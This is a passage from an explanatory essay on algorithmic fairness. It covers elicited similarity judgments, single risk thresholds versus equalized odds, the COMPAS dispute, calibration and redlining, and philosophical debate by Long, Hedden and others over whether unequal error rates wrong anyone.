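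Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 undergraduates, who each judged 50 random pairs of defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. For each pair, they said only whether the two defendants should receive equal predictions.

Following some students' views added much more error than following others'. Without constraints, the best model made wrong predictions for 32% of defendants. For some students, the model could match their judgments much more closely with only a little more error. For others, it could do hardly better than by mixing its predictions with random guesses. Error rates were generally higher for students who constrained more pairs, but even among those who chose about 16 pairs, the rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. When the researchers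 combined all 1,432 constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for all the difficulty in satisfying the set without adding error.

The study shows that a developer can build a model from such judgments. However, the students were not defendants, judges or victims of crime, and the researchers warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers. Asking people also doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone must still decide whom to ask and how to weigh conflicting answers.

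Pairwise judgments compare how two people are treated, so they can't rule out treating everyone badly. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they hit everyone else too.

### When similar records mean different things

A measure of similarity can also reflect existing bias. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) gives an extreme example. A single yes-or-no feature always indicates a good outcome in the majority, which is two-thirds of the population, and a bad one in the minority. The most accurate rule that treats people with the same feature value alike is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. A rule that also used group membership would make no mistakes.

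Their more realistic case concerns advanced science courses. A talented student at a well-resourced school will probably have taken some, so having taken none suggests less talent. At a school that doesn't offer them, having taken none is not evidence about talent. A college that counts only the number of courses will treat students with none from these two schools as similar when they are not.

This is an objection to crude measures more than to individual fairness itself. A better measure would compare students by what they did with the courses available to them. Dwork and colleagues also allow deliberate adjustments, and mention colleges that add points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. In the elicitation study, a student who thought the police arrested minorities too readily could discount their criminal records. But each adjustment requires a judgment about how much disadvantage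 to correct for, and people who disagree about the cause of a difference between groups will disagree about that too.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, make this choice explicit. They estimate each person's merit from one feature they regard as relatively fair, such as credit history. They then match each person in the smaller group with the person in the other group whose estimate is closest, and compare the model's predictions for the two. One version uses the estimates unchanged. Another first shifts the disadvantaged group's estimates so that both groups have the same average. Further versions compare only people whose true outcome is positive, which brings the measure close to equal opportunity.

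On four data sets, making predictions more equal between matched people usually made them less equal between groups, though in a few cases giving some weight to both kinds of equality improved both. On ProPublica's data, training for equality between matched people who reoffended raised the average ratio of their predicted risks to 0.83, where 1 is equality, and lowered accuracy from about 97% to 94%. Those accuracies are surprisingly high, given that Jung and colleagues' best model was right only 68% of the time on data from the same source. They may depend on information a court wouldn't have when making a decision.

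These matched comparisons also protect individuals less than they seem to, because the constraint is still on an average. Rahman and colleagues average the ratios over all pairs, so a pair with a ratio of 0.5 and another with a ratio of 1.5 average to 1, which counts as perfectly equal. Yet in both pairs, one person is treated much worse than a similar person.

### What people involved in hiring ask for

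In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people at and around Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works, about what they mean by fairness. The agency's software recommends candidates from a database of over 160,000 CVs, and recruiters decide whom to contact. The interviewees were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of companies that hire.

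Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewers first asked what fairness in hiring meant to the participant, then gave their own definition. They presented hypothetical cases, such as a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men, and asked about personal experiences of unfairness. Finally, they asked how to judge whether a list of 20 recommended candidates was fair.

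At first, participants overwhelmingly described fairness in individual terms. They said a candidate with the right qualifications should be considered, whatever her age, gender or origin. Kaya and Bogers combine these answers into a definition under which all qualified candidates for a job should have the same probability of being seen, contacted or able to apply. This is the part of meritocratic fairness that concerns qualified people. It is stricter than equal opportunity, which requires equal chances only on average.

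When participants turned to the lists, they began to talk about groups, and many wanted to compare the shortlist with the pool of available candidates. One recruiter said it would be a problem if 18 of the 20 people on the list were women when the pool was evenly split. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the measure closest to what participants wanted is conditional demographic parity, which here means that a qualified candidate's chance of selection shouldn't depend on gender. This resembles equal opportunity, except that the recruiter judges who is qualified from a CV instead of waiting to see who succeeds in the job.

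The shift doesn't necessarily mean that participants changed their minds. The definition the interviewers gave them was about systems performing differently for different groups, and the hypothetical cases drew attention to gender and other group characteristics. The task may also have mattered, because a list shows how many women it contains but not which equally qualified candidates were left out. The sample was small and tied to one agency, and the researchers acknowledge that the job seekers could have been more diverse.

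Participants disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One employee wanted to include personality and another wanted to include cultural fit. Either criterion could let an employer exclude the same people while giving a different reason. Kaya and Bogers warn that even skills and experience may reflect past discrimination, and they leave open who should decide which candidates are qualified.

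A selection can meet either the individual or the group standard without meeting the other, even when everyone agrees on who is qualified. Suppose 25 people are qualified for a job, 5 of them women, and a recruiter contacts 5 people. One participant thought it would be normal for one in five of those contacted to be a woman. If the recruiter takes the first five names and one happens to be a woman, she contacts a fifth of the qualified women and a fifth of the qualified men. But the other 20 candidates had no chance of being contacted, as an employee in the agency's HR department recognized when she described stopping after the first page of results. Drawing five names at random would give all 25 the same chance, although the shortlist might then contain no women.

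## The view that people of equal risk should be treated alike

Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity between people, and there is disagreement about which measure to use. One answer is to compare people by risk alone, so that two loan applicants are similar if they are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow and apply one threshold to everyone. This rule generally violates equalized odds, which they see as a flaw in equalized odds rather than in the rule.

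### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a court must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Let r be the probability that he would commit a violent crime if released, b the benefit of preventing such a crime and c the harm of detaining him. Detention has an expected benefit of r × b, so it is worthwhile only if r is greater than c/b. If b is four times c, the threshold is 25%. A court that detained a defendant with a 20% risk and released one with a 30% risk could swap them and prevent more crime with the same number of people in jail.

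Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that a single risk threshold best balances preventing crime against detaining people if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. If the court must also equalize detention rates or false positive rates across groups, the best rule sets a different threshold for each group. The proof doesn't cover full equalized odds, which usually also requires some randomness. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends the result to fairness measures based on how decisions affect people's welfare. Under some of these measures, the best rule can favour the people in a group who are least likely to have the predicted outcome.

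Corbett-Davies and Goel also defend the single threshold as fair because everyone faces the same standard. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when a decision maker gives up something of value to avoid dealing with a group, as when a bank turns away profitable customers. A bank that uses accurate estimates and the right threshold doesn't discriminate in this way. In some settings, the harms and benefits of decisions also fall mostly within one community. For example, most victims of violent crime know the offender, so releasing too many dangerous defendants from one group mainly harms other members of that group.

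Accurate risk estimates may have to account for group membership. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, and in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that ignored sex would hold women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a similar example about diabetes in the journal version of the paper. If doctors screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, but the estimates ignore race, they in effect screen White patients once their actual risk reaches about 1% and Asian patients once it reaches about 3%.

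Corbett-Davies and Goel would accept different thresholds for different people when the costs or benefits of a decision differ. For example, detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and a college may value a diverse class. They would set the thresholds by weighing these costs and benefits, not by requiring error rates to match.

### Why error rates differ under a single threshold

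Suppose a bank knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying, which is either 80% or 20%, and lends to everyone with a chance above 50%. Group A has more of the applicants with an 80% chance. The table gives the expected results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 80% chance of repaying | 70 | 30 |
| Applicants with a 20% chance of repaying | 30 | 70 |
| Applicants who would repay | 62 | 38 |
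| – accepted | 56 | 24 |
| Applicants who would default | 38 | 62 |
| – accepted | 14 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 37% | 10% |

The bank estimates each person's chance of repaying perfectly and treats people with the same chance alike. But both error rates differ by 27 percentage points between the groups. In Group B, 14 of the 38 people who would repay looked like bad risks, compared with 6 of 62 in Group A.

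To satisfy equalized odds, the bank could refuse 15 of the 70 stronger applicants in Group A and lend to 15 of the 70 weaker applicants in Group B. Both groups would then have a TPR of about 71% and an FPR of about 29%. But the bank would be refusing 15 people with an 80% chance of repaying while lending to 15 with a 20% chance, and the number of correct decisions would fall from 160 to 142. In this example, the bank can satisfy equalized odds and treat people of equal risk alike only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan.

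Comparing marginal applicants, those who only just qualify, shows whether a bank holds both groups to the same standard. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they depend on how many people in each group have each level of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Repayment rates have the same problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, point out that these rates can differ between groups without any discrimination. If most successful applicants in one group have a 95% chance of repaying and most in the other have a 60% chance, the groups' repayment rates will differ even if everyone faced the same 50% threshold. So a higher repayment rate on loans to minority applicants than on loans to white applicants doesn't by itself show that the bank demands more of minorities.

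Exactly equal rates would be a coincidence. The journal version proves that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best decision rule violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gaps will be, but even a small difference in base rates can produce a sizeable gap. In the US survey data in the diabetes example, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have the disease. With accurate risk estimates and a 1.5% screening threshold, doctors would screen 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the White Americans who don't.

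### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. In the original bank example, which satisfies equalized odds, the PPV was 92% in Group A (48 of 52 loans) and 77% in Group B (24 of 31).

The difference follows from the base rates. If a group's base rate is p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of false positives to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the FPR gives

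FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

The FPR for Group A is 1.5 × 1/12 × 0.8, or 10%. For Group B, it is 3/7 × 7/24 × 0.8, also 10%. If the bank wanted a PPV of 92% in Group B too and kept the TPR at 80%, it could lend to only 2 of the 70 people who would default, an FPR of about 3%.

Chouldechova uses this equation to show that when base rates differ, a predictor with equal PPVs usually can't have equal false positive and false negative rates. An exception is a predictor that makes no false positives. A bank that lent to 40 of the 60 good borrowers in Group A, 20 of the 30 in Group B and no defaulters would have a PPV of 100% and a TPR of 67% in both groups. But 67% of the people it rejected in Group A would have defaulted, compared with 88% in Group B. If the default rates among rejected applicants must also match, a predictor that beats chance has to be perfect.

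Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar theorem for scores. They require calibration in the strict sense, in which scores match actual frequencies. A group's average score must then equal its base rate p. If x is the average score of its qualified members and y that of its unqualified members, p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and so

y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x).

If qualified applicants score 0.8 on average in both groups, unqualified applicants must average 0.3 in Group A but only about 0.09 in Group B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect, with every qualified applicant scoring 1 and every unqualified applicant scoring 0.

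Corbett-Davies and Goel think equal error rates and equal PPVs are both poor measures of fairness. Both depend on how risk is distributed within each group, and neither shows whether the groups faced the same threshold. For this reason, they don't see a real loss in these theorems, which many people read as showing that any predictor must sacrifice one kind of fairness to achieve another.

### The COMPAS figures

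The dispute over COMPAS shows the same conflict in real data. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long gives the counts behind ProPublica's false positive rates. ProPublica treated scores from 5 to 10 as high risk and measured reoffending by rearrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high risk, among those not rearrested (FPR) | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
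| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The scores were nevertheless roughly calibrated. Chouldechova compared rearrest rates at each score from 1 to 10 and found them similar for black and white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS defended it by arguing that its predictions were about equally reliable for both races.

The equation above helps explain how both sides could be right. The FPR was 1.9 times as high for black defendants. Their base-rate term, p/(1 − p), was about 1.6 times as high, and their TPR was about 1.4 times as high (72% against 52%). Their PPV was slightly higher, at about 63% against 59%, which reduced the FPR ratio by about 15%. One would also expect a higher TPR when a single cut-off applies to a group with more high scores. None of this shows why the rearrest rates differed or whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

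Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to estimate what equal false positive rates would require. They predicted rearrest for violent offences, the rate of which was 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants, and assumed that the best threshold for detention was a 25% risk. The least harmful way to equalize the false positive rates was to replace that single threshold with one of 17% for one group and 31% for the other.

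The 2018 paper assigns the 17% threshold to black defendants and the 31% threshold to white defendants, but the two appear to be swapped. Under a common threshold, black defendants have the higher false positive rate, and a court can lower it only by raising their threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves argue that white defendants would face an overly strict threshold and black communities would suffer from an overly lenient one. The journal version doesn't correct the figures because its discussion of error rates uses the diabetes example instead.

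With the thresholds in the correct order, the court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this harms both groups, because some relatively low-risk white defendants go to jail and most of the additional crime falls on black communities. The argument depends on 25% being the right threshold for everyone. They accept that detention might do more harm to black defendants or their families. If it does, a higher threshold for black defendants could be justified, but there is no reason to expect that threshold to equalize false positive rates.

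A higher threshold helps a group only if a positive prediction leads to something bad. Long imagines a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to be at higher risk than white defendants to qualify.

The journal version reports a similar effect in data on about 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients from a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. The programme has roughly 1,000 places. If they went to the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 205 of those enrolled would be Black and 758 would be people who went on to have high costs. Equalizing false negative rates would reduce these numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of the Black patients who had them, and equalizing the rates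 meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, and equalizing the rates enrolled more of them.

### Equal rates through worse predictions

Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the argument that equal error rates encourage better data collection, because a high false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean poor information. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well scores rank people. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their model had an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so it ranked black defendants slightly better even though they had a much higher false positive rate.

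They then deliberately made the model worse for black defendants by combining low-risk and high-risk defendants into larger and larger groups and giving everyone in a group its average risk. The threshold stayed at 25%. A defendant with a 2% risk and one with a 40% risk, for example, would both get a score of 21%, and the court would release both. As the scores moved towards the average for black defendants, which was below the threshold, the court detained fewer of them, including fewer who would have reoffended.

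The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The black defendants whom the court still detained were no longer the riskiest but, as Corbett-Davies and Goel put it, "simply unlucky". A developer could therefore meet a requirement for equal false positive rates by discarding information about the group it was meant to protect.

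This objection is strong against equal false positive rates alone, but weaker against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. Averaging the scores lowers both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) for black defendants. With calibrated scores, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 2 × AUC − 1, which is 14 percentage points when the AUC is 0.57. For white defendants, the difference would be about 24 points if the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders followed bell curves of equal width. The degraded model would then violate equalized odds unless the court also degraded its predictions for white defendants.

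A group's false positive rate can also fall while its members are treated worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences committed mostly by black people. The new defendants are unlikely to commit violent crimes, so the courts release them before trial. If this added 1,000 black defendants to ProPublica's data, all rated low risk and none rearrested, the false positive rate for black defendants would drop from 44.9% to 28.8%, even though the same 805 people would still be false positives and 1,000 more would have been arrested.

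### How calibrated scores can hide discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel think risk scores should generally be calibrated, but they don't propose calibration as a replacement for equal error rates, because a bank could score applicants only by postcode and its scores could still be calibrated. This would resemble redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods.

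Suppose Groups A and B in the example of the 80% and 20% applicants are two neighbourhoods, and black and white applicants within each neighbourhood are equally likely to repay. A bank that wants to avoid black borrowers, most of whom live in B, scores applicants by address alone. It gives everyone in A a score of 62% and everyone in B a score of 38%. These scores are calibrated, since they match the repayment rates for both races. With a threshold of 50%, the bank accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in B, including the 30 people with an 80% chance of repaying.

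The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, but Corbett-Davies and Goel can still condemn it because it didn't estimate risk as well as it could have, and it loses money as a result. Its correct decisions fall from 160 to 124. But an outsider who sees only the scores and outcomes can't tell that the bank ignored useful information. To find out, a regulator would need to know what data the bank had or could reasonably have collected.

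Error rates could give the regulator a reason to investigate. If 90% of black applicants live in neighbourhood B and 90% of white applicants live in A, the bank accepts 15% of the black applicants who would repay and 94% of the white applicants who would. If it used the individual estimates instead, it would accept 67% and 89%. Because a gap of 22 points remains even then, a gap alone doesn't prove that the bank is redlining, but a gap of 79 points calls for an explanation. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) similarly proposes judging differences in error rates after accounting for differences in base rates.

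Checking calibration can also fail to reveal careless mistakes. In the journal version's diabetes example, a model trained on inaccurate ages and body measurements for Asian patients remains calibrated but recommends screening 97% of them instead of 81%. If calibration means only that a score corresponds to the same risk in every group, even a score that ranks everyone in reverse can be calibrated.

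Others question whether fairness requires calibration at all. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary decisions such as hiring, we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias.

### When a calibrated score allows equal error rates

The impossibility theorems apply when a single output must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. They prove that this is possible with a common threshold if, in every group, the share of people who have the outcome is at least as high as the threshold among those accepted and below the threshold among those rejected.

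The original bank example meets this condition. Among accepted applicants, 92% in Group A and 77% in Group B would repay. Among rejected applicants, 25% in Group A and 9% in Group B would. The bank could score each applicant by the repayment rate for her group and decision. These four scores are calibrated, and any threshold between 25% and 77% reproduces the original decisions, which satisfy equalized odds.

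Reich and Vijaykumar give a method for finding the most accurate scores that are calibrated and allow equal error rates. When they applied it to COMPAS, it removed the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. But it randomly changes some people's scores, so two defendants with the same original score can end up on different sides of the threshold. They acknowledge that equal error rates generally require less accurate decisions, even when the scores are calibrated. Their result therefore reconciles equal error rates with calibration, but not with the view that decision makers should treat people alike when their best estimates of risk are the same.

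They also tested a version that equalizes only true positive rates. They used a US household survey with over 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They compared people with at most a secondary education to those with more, and assumed a lender that requires a score of about 0.9.

| Method | Lender's loss | TPR (more, less educated) | FPR (more, less educated) |
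|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, most accurate scores | 0.517 | 79.5%, 66.1% | 34.1%, 25.5% |
| All variables, calibrated scores with equal TPRs | 0.532 | 72.7%, 72.7% | 29.9%, 33.9% |
| Sensitive variables left out, most accurate scores | 0.591 | 60.3%, 51.8% | 20.2%, 23.0% |

Reich and Vijaykumar's method gives more loans to creditworthy people in both groups and reduces the lender's loss compared with leaving out sensitive variables, which they describe as common practice. The gain for both groups comes from using more information, which Corbett-Davies and Goel also recommend. Compared with the most accurate scores, the method helps less educated applicants who would repay, but it lowers the acceptance rate of more educated applicants who would repay by nearly seven percentage points and increases the lender's loss by about 3%.

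## Whether unequal error rates wrong anyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates largely because of the decisions they would require. Philosophers have asked whether unequal error rates wrong anyone in the first place. If a bank turns away a larger share of qualified people in Group B than in Group A, does a qualified person in Group B have a complaint that a qualified person in Group A lacks? Anyone the bank wrongly rejects can complain about the mistake itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes non-comparative complaints like this one from comparative complaints, in which a person objects to how she fares relative to others. Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates support a comparative complaint.

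### A student with an undeserved B

The philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal error rates don't wrong anyone. In his main example, a teacher grades the papers of two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade. A false positive is a B for a paper that deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
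| – given a B | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| – given a B | 8 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of Bs that are undeserved | 20% | 20% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that the grading was unfair to his section, because students there who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher used the same rubric for everyone and a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section.

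Long turns this into a general argument with three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in a person's group gives her no reason to wish that she belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives people no reason to wish that they belonged to another group, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that inequality.
3. If nobody in a group has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group's members.

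He concludes that unequal false positive rates are not sufficient for unfairness, and says that similar arguments apply to false negative rates. If he is right, violating either half of equalized odds does not by itself give anyone grounds for complaint.

In a variation, the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, 3 of them undeserved. The false positive rate in Section 1 rises to 15%, still far below the 40% in Section 2. But 25% of the Bs in Section 1 are now undeserved, and Long thinks Filbert should prefer to be in Section 2. So a group can face the harsher standard even though its false positive rate is lower.

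Long does accept some complaints based on group differences. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and a court detains everyone who scores 8. A black defendant with that score then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The black defendant has good reason to want to be held to the same standard as white defendants. Long therefore holds that fairness requires calibration once the court has chosen appropriate thresholds.

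### What Filbert's risk was

Filbert and Long use different figures for the risk of an undeserved B. The figure depends on what we already know about the student.

| What we know about the student | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the section | 7% | 13% |
| The paper deserves an A | 10% | 40% |
| The paper received a B | 20% | 20% |

Filbert relies on the second row and Long on the third. But the third row covers only students who got a B, so it can't show how likely an A paper was to get a B. A better defence of Long's first premise is that Filbert's own paper would have received the same grade in either section.

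That defence leaves open why the rates differ. If the A papers in both sections were alike and the teacher looked only at the papers, we would expect the teacher to misjudge the same share in each section. A gap of 10% against 40% suggests that the A papers in Section 2 looked weaker, that the teacher took the section into account, or that chance played a part. The same error rates could therefore arise whether or not Filbert has a complaint about his section. He has one if the teacher expected less of Section 2, but not if most of its A papers were borderline, because a borderline paper would have been just as likely to be misjudged in Section 1.

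The example also treats the two sections less equally than it seems. The teacher gives 20 As in Section 1, of which 18 are deserved, and 10 in Section 2, of which 6 are deserved. The Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but 90% of the As are deserved in Section 1 and 60% in Section 2.

Race and neighbourhood differ from discussion sections because they can affect the evidence about a person. Suppose a reliable borrower has a thin credit record because lenders have long avoided her neighbourhood. If she had grown up elsewhere, she might have been just as reliable and had a better record. She has a reason to wish she belonged to the other group, but that reason is what happened to her record, not the error rate. This case is consistent with Long's first premise only because the premise concerns the rate alone. To find out whether a real gap in error rates reflects this kind of complaint,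 one would have to compare the records of equally qualified people in the two groups and explain any difference.

Others might reject the third premise. They would say that an unjustified inequality between races or sexes matters morally even if no individual can show that she lost out because of her race or sex. If a welfare office helps 80% of the boys who need support and 70% of the girls, they would call this unfair without first asking whether any particular girl would have done better as a boy. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, sides with Long here. He finds it puzzling to say that a procedure treats a group unfairly when it treats none of the group's members unfairly.

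### Raising grades and drawing lots

Long also argues that if unequal false positive rates were unfair, fairness would always give us some reason to adjust the thresholds until the rates matched. The teacher would have a reason to raise some grades in Section 2 or lower some in Section 1. Long thinks there is no such reason, not even a weak one that other considerations outweigh.

Long's argument assumes that the teacher can close the gap only by changing the standard. She could instead reread the papers. If she caught all six undeserved Bs, both false positive rates would fall to zero and she would have applied one standard throughout. Someone who thinks unequal error rates are unfair could therefore say that they give us a reason to improve accuracy, and to shift thresholds only if we can't improve it. Long's argument still works against anyone who would shift the grades when no further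 evidence is available.

Long traces the intuition that equal error rates are fair to cases without uncertainty. In one example, a caving trip is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but they have only 120 places. The fair solution is a lottery in which each of the 150 has a 20% chance of missing out (Long's text prints 25%, apparently a slip). Qualified men and qualified women are then equally likely to be turned away.

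Now suppose the organisers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height imperfectly. They can't hold a lottery among the people who are short enough, because they don't know who they are. To equalize the odds, they would have to exclude women with strides they would accept in men, even though a man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Long thinks we wrongly carry over to this case a demand that makes sense when the organisers know everyone's height.

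### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's coin example, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, removes everything that might make a prediction suspect. The algorithm predicts from a label that gives each coin's true chance of landing heads, and people are assigned to rooms purely at random. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
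| Predicted heads | 12 coins of 0.75 | 10 coins of 0.6 |
| – landed heads, tails | 9, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Predicted tails | 8 coins of 0.125 | 10 coins of 0.4 |
| – landed heads, tails | 1, 7 | 4, 6 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |

The people in Room B face more errors of both kinds because their coins are harder to predict. Yet the algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each coin, and predicts better than any alternative. Hedden asks whether the algorithm is unfair to anyone because of their room, meaning that the room causes or explains how it treats them. He answers that it is perfectly fair, and concludes that unequal error rates can't be unfair in themselves, even to a small degree.

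The base rates in the example are equal, since ten of the twenty coins in each room land heads. Erman, Furendal and Möller note in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that the well-known conflict between fairness criteria arises only when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. Hedden's algorithm violates equalized odds even though the base rates are equal. It also violates eight other statistical criteria on his list, including equal predictive value, since 75% of the heads predictions are right in Room A and 60% in Room B. It satisfies only one criterion on the list, calibration in the strict sense.

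Hedden adds a version with real behaviour, in which any calibrated algorithm predicts an outcome such as loan default and the borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room, even if past injustice shaped the borrowers' records.

Several philosophers think Hedden's example is too unlike the cases that matter. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, sympathise with the objection that Hedden's algorithm is given the objective chances. Nobody knows a defendant's objective chance of reoffending, if he has one at all. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with Viganò and others. They claim in its subtitle that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike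 races, are not the basis of historical oppression and don't influence how people behave. But he needs only one fair algorithm with unequal error rates to show that fairness doesn't always require equal ones. A defender of equalized odds can accept this and limit the criterion to socially important groups and to predictions made without known chances, but would then need to explain why those features matter.

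In another reply, reported by Nielsen and Stewart, Søgaard and colleagues object that one can't test Hedden's algorithm on a fresh random sample, the way developers test real models. If new people and coins were randomly assigned to the two rooms, both rooms would have the same expected error rate. The gap exists only given a particular assignment, whereas gaps between races can persist from one sample to the next.

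One could repair the example by having a doorkeeper always send people with clear-cut coins to Room A. The gap in error rates would then persist, and predicting from the labels would still seem fair, because each label contains everything relevant to how the coin will land. Real predictions have no such label. The example therefore strongly supports the view that unequal error rates are harmless when the evidence about everyone is complete, but supports it less when the evidence is better for some groups than for others.

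### Judging people by what they are like at the time

One defence of equalized odds responds by changing what counts as qualified. The original criterion sorts people by what they go on to do, which may depend on luck. The revised criterion sorts them by what they are like when the bank or court decides. A borrower is qualified if her real chance of repaying is high enough to justify a loan, whether or not she eventually repays. Let Q = 1 for people who are qualified in this sense and Q = 0 for the rest. Procedural fairness then requires

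Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Q = q) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Q = q), for q = 0 and q = 1,

where the probabilities are objective chances and not the decision maker's own estimates.

This answers the coin example. If a "heads person" is someone whose coin has a better than even chance of landing heads, Hedden's algorithm classifies everyone correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms. Likewise, a bank that knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and applies one threshold never misjudges who is a good risk, though its error rates may differ between groups when measured by who repaid.

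The revised criterion still has consequences when the evidence is poor. Suppose two groups each contain 50 strong applicants, who each have an 80% chance of repaying, and 50 weak ones, who each have a 20% chance. The bank sees only whether an applicant's credit record is good or bad.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a good record | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Weak applicants with a good record | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
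| Repayment rate, good record | 74% | 62% |
| Repayment rate, bad record | 26% | 38% |

A bank that lends whenever the chance of repayment exceeds 50% will accept everyone with a good record and reject everyone else. Its estimates are calibrated, and it applies the same threshold to both groups. But it rejects 10% of the strong applicants in Group A and 30% of those in Group B, so it violates the revised criterion. A strong applicant rejected in Group B can say that she was as good a risk as the strong applicants in Group A, and that the bank was more likely to miss this because records in her group are less informative.

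Equalized odds might matter most for disadvantaged groups because poverty and exclusion can make people look unqualified on paper when they are not. A court that treats an unstable job history as a sign of danger will misjudge a larger share of the harmless people in a group with fewer secure jobs.

The revised criterion is hard to apply in practice because it depends on facts that nobody can observe. A bank can count how many borrowers repaid but not how many had a high chance of repaying. Nielsen and Stewart's doubts about objective chances therefore apply to this defence as much as to Hedden's coins. A bank could also treat people unfairly and be unable to find out. Defenders accept that fairness can depend on facts outside the decision maker's evidence. One reason to agree is that a bank could otherwise avoid unfairness by learning as little as possible.

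Long can explain part of this without equalized odds. He accepts that people may object to a calibrated procedure that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary. If the bank could easily get better records for Group B, both sides can criticise the bank. They disagree when the bank has done all it reasonably can and Group B's records are still worse.

### The same outcome or the same evidence

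Supporters of equalized odds compare people who share a true outcome or qualification, while critics compare people about whom the decision maker has the same evidence. Hinsch has held both positions. In 2023 he treated a model's true positive and true negative rates as an index of fairness, but in 2026 he called this a mistake and argued that only equal predictive values are required for procedural fairness.

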